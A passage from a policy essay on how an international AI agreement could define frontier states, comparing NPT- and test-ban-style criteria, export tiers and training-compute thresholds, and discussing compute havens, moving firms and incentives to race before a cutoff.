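The third view is that the wider group matters even if it never catches up, because its members could reach a dangerous level of capability a few years after the leaders. This view rests on Woodward and Rogoyski's remark that a determined state can always build last year's model. They were warning about relying on such a model for defence, since an attacker may have a better one, but their remark also implies that an agreement to keep a capability from spreading has to cover many countries.

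The trend since 2020 suggests that the largest training runs now use around 5 × 10^27 operations. If so, and if training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would take about 2.3 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2029. Jupiter could do that in nine months, and a single gigafactory with 100,000 chips no faster than H100s could do it in a little over two months.

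These times cover only the final run, and methods may improve faster than that, or more slowly if the leaders stopped. The date could easily be off by two years in either direction, but the effect on the table is large:

- **France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada** move from states that couldn't keep up to states that could probably build such a model alone by around 2030.
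- **India and Israel** are no longer borderline. The yearly cost of keeping up is what counted against them, and a fixed level has to be reached only once.
- **The UAE and Saudi Arabia** change more than any other buyers of American chips, because one or two deliveries under local control would be enough for a fixed level.
- **Singapore, Taiwan and the Netherlands** could all afford a cluster of Jupiter's size, which would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices. They would be short of a team, and AI that does research work may make that shortage easier to overcome.

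Russia's change of verdict has the most serious consequences. On Epoch AI's median estimate, a cluster of 24,000 H100s is less than 4 per cent of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. So export controls may not stop Russia from reaching the frontier of 2026, though they can keep it from reaching that of 2030.

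## How an agreement could put the line in writing

The verdicts on individual states all rest on judgement, and several carry low confidence, so a treaty can't rely on them. Inspectors and customs officers need a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and no government will accept a lower status because an analyst thinks it could build a frontier model within a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that arms-control treaties often use numbers because negotiators would otherwise argue over what the words mean.

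Existing treaties and export rules suggest that drafters could define the line by a past act, a list of infrastructure, a list that a leading power draws up, or a technical threshold. A good rule would pick out the two frontier holders and the second-tier states, because an agreement on restraint needs them most.

### A past act

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. Article IX sets that date, as shown in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

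The rule is clear partly because it is almost impossible to change. An amendment needs a majority of the treaty's members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board. Almost all the states without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the treaty and kept their promise not to acquire them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after leaving.

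An AI agreement might define a frontier state as one where a resident developer had completed a training run of a given size by a given date. By published estimates, a threshold of 10^25 operations and a date in mid-2025 would include the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, but not Britain, South Korea, Germany or Japan. Saudi Arabia would qualify through one model from an oil company. A threshold of 10^26 would probably leave only the United States. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the leading models by about three months, seems to have been trained with a quarter of that many operations. The higher threshold would be useless because it would put China among the states that have never built a frontier model.

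Proof would also be harder to get. Seismometers detect nuclear explosions from other continents, but nobody can detect a past training run from abroad, and the leading developers no longer publish the details. The parties would depend on company records, which a government might want to inflate if the status brought privileges or hide if it brought inspections.

### Listed infrastructure

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 states named in its Annex 2 ratify it. Its negotiators knew which states they wanted and then looked for criteria that would select them. Some governments insisted on including the five nuclear-weapon states and the three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan. Others refused a list that looked arbitrary or contained only those eight.

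FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis, explains the compromise. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, formally participated in that year's session, and appeared in the IAEA's tables of power or research reactors. One day before the cut-off, the conference had agreed to admit Israel and other new members. The participation requirement excluded Yugoslavia because governments disagreed about who had inherited its seat.

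These neutral-looking criteria also brought in Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, and gave each of them a veto over whether the treaty could take effect. But most of the holdouts are nuclear-armed states that any sensible list would have included. A draft conference declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) expressed regret that the nuclear-weapon states yet to ratify had made no tangible progress towards doing so since 2023.

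For AI, the obvious substitute for a reactor is a large data centre. A threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents on one site would include China, because of Huawei's Horinger campus, and Armenia, once its 50,000 chips are running. The clusters that trained the best French and Korean models are far smaller, so France and South Korea would qualify only if a cloud company had built a site that large there. Raising the threshold to 100,000 would exclude Armenia, but also Horinger, which has about 81,000.

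A drafter could add a political criterion, as the test-ban negotiators did. Membership of the G20 would cover the United States, China and every second-tier state except Israel and the United Arab Emirates. It would also leave out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the best chips and whose status is as awkward as Yugoslavia's was. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan under nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

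### A leading power's list

The chip-export tiers that Washington drew up in January 2025 were the easiest kind of rule to apply, since an official only had to look up a country's name, but they were a poor test of ability. The top tier included Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand but not India, Israel or the UAE, and China shared the bottom tier with Iran. The tiers reflected how far Washington trusted each government, which is a reasonable basis for selling chips but is little help to an inspector trying to determine who could train a model.

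Such a list is also easy to change, and the US government dropped this one before companies had to comply with it. A government would be unwise to give up an AI programme in return for a status that another government can withdraw.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes replacing this discretion with a rule in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted in July 2025. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had certified as following its safeguards. The rule is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which bars members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. A state that failed certification could come into compliance and ask for reassessment.

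The line in Belfield's scheme therefore separates compliant from non-compliant states, whatever their ability. The scheme needs active support from only a few suppliers, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent it if they lack effective regulation, and thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. China's likely absence is the proposal's main weakness as an agreement on restraint. The scheme could stop a chip buyer from becoming a frontier holder, but it would do much less to restrain the one rival that is already at the frontier.

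### A technical threshold

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid sorting states by ability. Their draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. It sets the same limits for every member:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
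- Further training of models that already exist may use no more than 10^23 operations.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared facility, open to inspection.

The equality would not extend to governance, because the United States and China would form the initial executive council and each would have a veto. Members would restrict chip exports to states outside the agreement, and could move from sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project.

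These numbers make more sense as a limit on conduct than as a test of which states are capable. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 290 H100s for 100 days and costs about $1.4 million in chip rental, so almost any state could pass such a test. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer could hardly break the main limit using undeclared chips without assembling an illegal cluster. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily locate a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

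### Why company thresholds age badly

Legislators have already written training thresholds into law, but they wrote them to decide which companies owe extra paperwork and testing.

| Rule | Training operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
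| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, among other criteria | In force since January 2026 |

The dates for Europe come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. Amendments that year postponed other parts of the Act, but National Law Review notes that the duties for the largest models kept their timetable. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues record, so the American threshold survives in state law. California is still working out how to implement its version, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, examines that work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

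Congress could override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Senate negotiators also want to override them and to let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The European threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023. Since then, the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and training methods have improved perhaps 2.8-fold a year. As a result, a single threshold can't both single out the largest models and mark a fixed level of capability. Starting from 10^25 at the end of 2023, it would have had to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 by now for the first purpose and fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 for the second.

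Company regulators mostly want the threshold to rise. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for this to spare local firms, and that the European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Belfield likewise says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

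An agreement to keep a dangerous capability from spreading must lower its threshold over time. Scher and colleagues argue that without a ban on research into better methods, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, though the research restriction is probably its least acceptable clause.

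A company threshold also counts only the computation used to train one model. That is enough to decide whether the developer must report, but it is a poor measure of a state's capability. The state might have the chips for a run ten times larger, or might have reached the same capability with less computation through distillation.

### Rented chips, moving firms and latecomers

An agreement could borrow wording from the NPT, whose safeguards cover nuclear material on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia on chips owned by an American firm, this wording would oblige Malaysia to report the run because it happened there, and China because a Chinese company controlled it. Counting the run twice does no harm if the only consequence is an inspection. But the same rule would make no sense for deciding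 status, because Malaysia would become a frontier state just by hosting foreign-owned chips.

The agreement would still not cover a company from one non-member state training a model in another. Belfield calls a state that invites such business a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to it, though that wouldn't remove the chips it already had.

A rule based on past acts is harder to apply when firms can move. If Mistral left for Abu Dhabi, France would keep the status that Mistral's models had earned, while the UAE would have the laboratory but be treated as a state without one. The NPT did not need to address this problem because governments ran the weapons programmes. An AI agreement would have to review each year where developers live and work, and treat the transfer of model weights and training code as seriously as the NPT treats help with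 building nuclear weapons.

If the cutoff date is frozen, states that reach the threshold after signing stay restricted however capable they become, and a government that cannot accept this can leave. States outside the agreement are harder to deal with. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a limit on computation agreed by China and the NATO states, which would leave out South Korea, Japan, India, Israel and the Gulf states. Finke chose this membership as a deliberately pessimistic case and expects members to press others to join.

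One of these outsiders then buys enough chips for a training run at the limit. Finke wants members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead, and recommends four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The NPT requires three months. Such a short period protects members from surprise, but it also means one ambitious outsider could cause the agreement to collapse within months.

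Letting members revise the limit gives them an alternative to leaving the agreement. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, so the United States or China could block it. Finke prefers a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. The NPT similarly had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

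### The reward for crossing early

The NPT's cut-off date fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify. A future date would encourage a race if only states above the line could go on training. Germany could use its Jupiter supercomputer to pass 10^26 operations in about four months, and Mistral could do it on its newest cluster in ten months. Treaty negotiations often take longer. A nuclear test proved that the bomb worked, but a developer can perform 10^26 operations on worthless data, so passing the threshold wouldn't show that the resulting model was good.

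If crossing the line brings inspections instead of privileges, the incentive reverses, and developers will stop just below it or divide their chips among sites that each fall under it. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to split clusters to stay under the line.

A universal cap leaves no higher status to compete for. But developers could keep models trained before the agreement, so every leading developer would still have a reason to finish one last, very large run before it took effect. The limit of 10^23 operations on further training makes such a model less useful as a starting point, but its owner could still run it.

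Backdating the line is the best defence, and for a cap this would mean a standstill on large training runs from the day talks begin. Both measures depend on reliable records of who had trained what by the relevant date. The company laws could help, because developers already have to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Governments that want the option of a backdated line should start keeping such records before negotiations begin.

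A fixed expiry date creates the same problem at the end of an agreement. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to scale up. The limits might then have to cover those preparations, which would be harder to police than the training itself.
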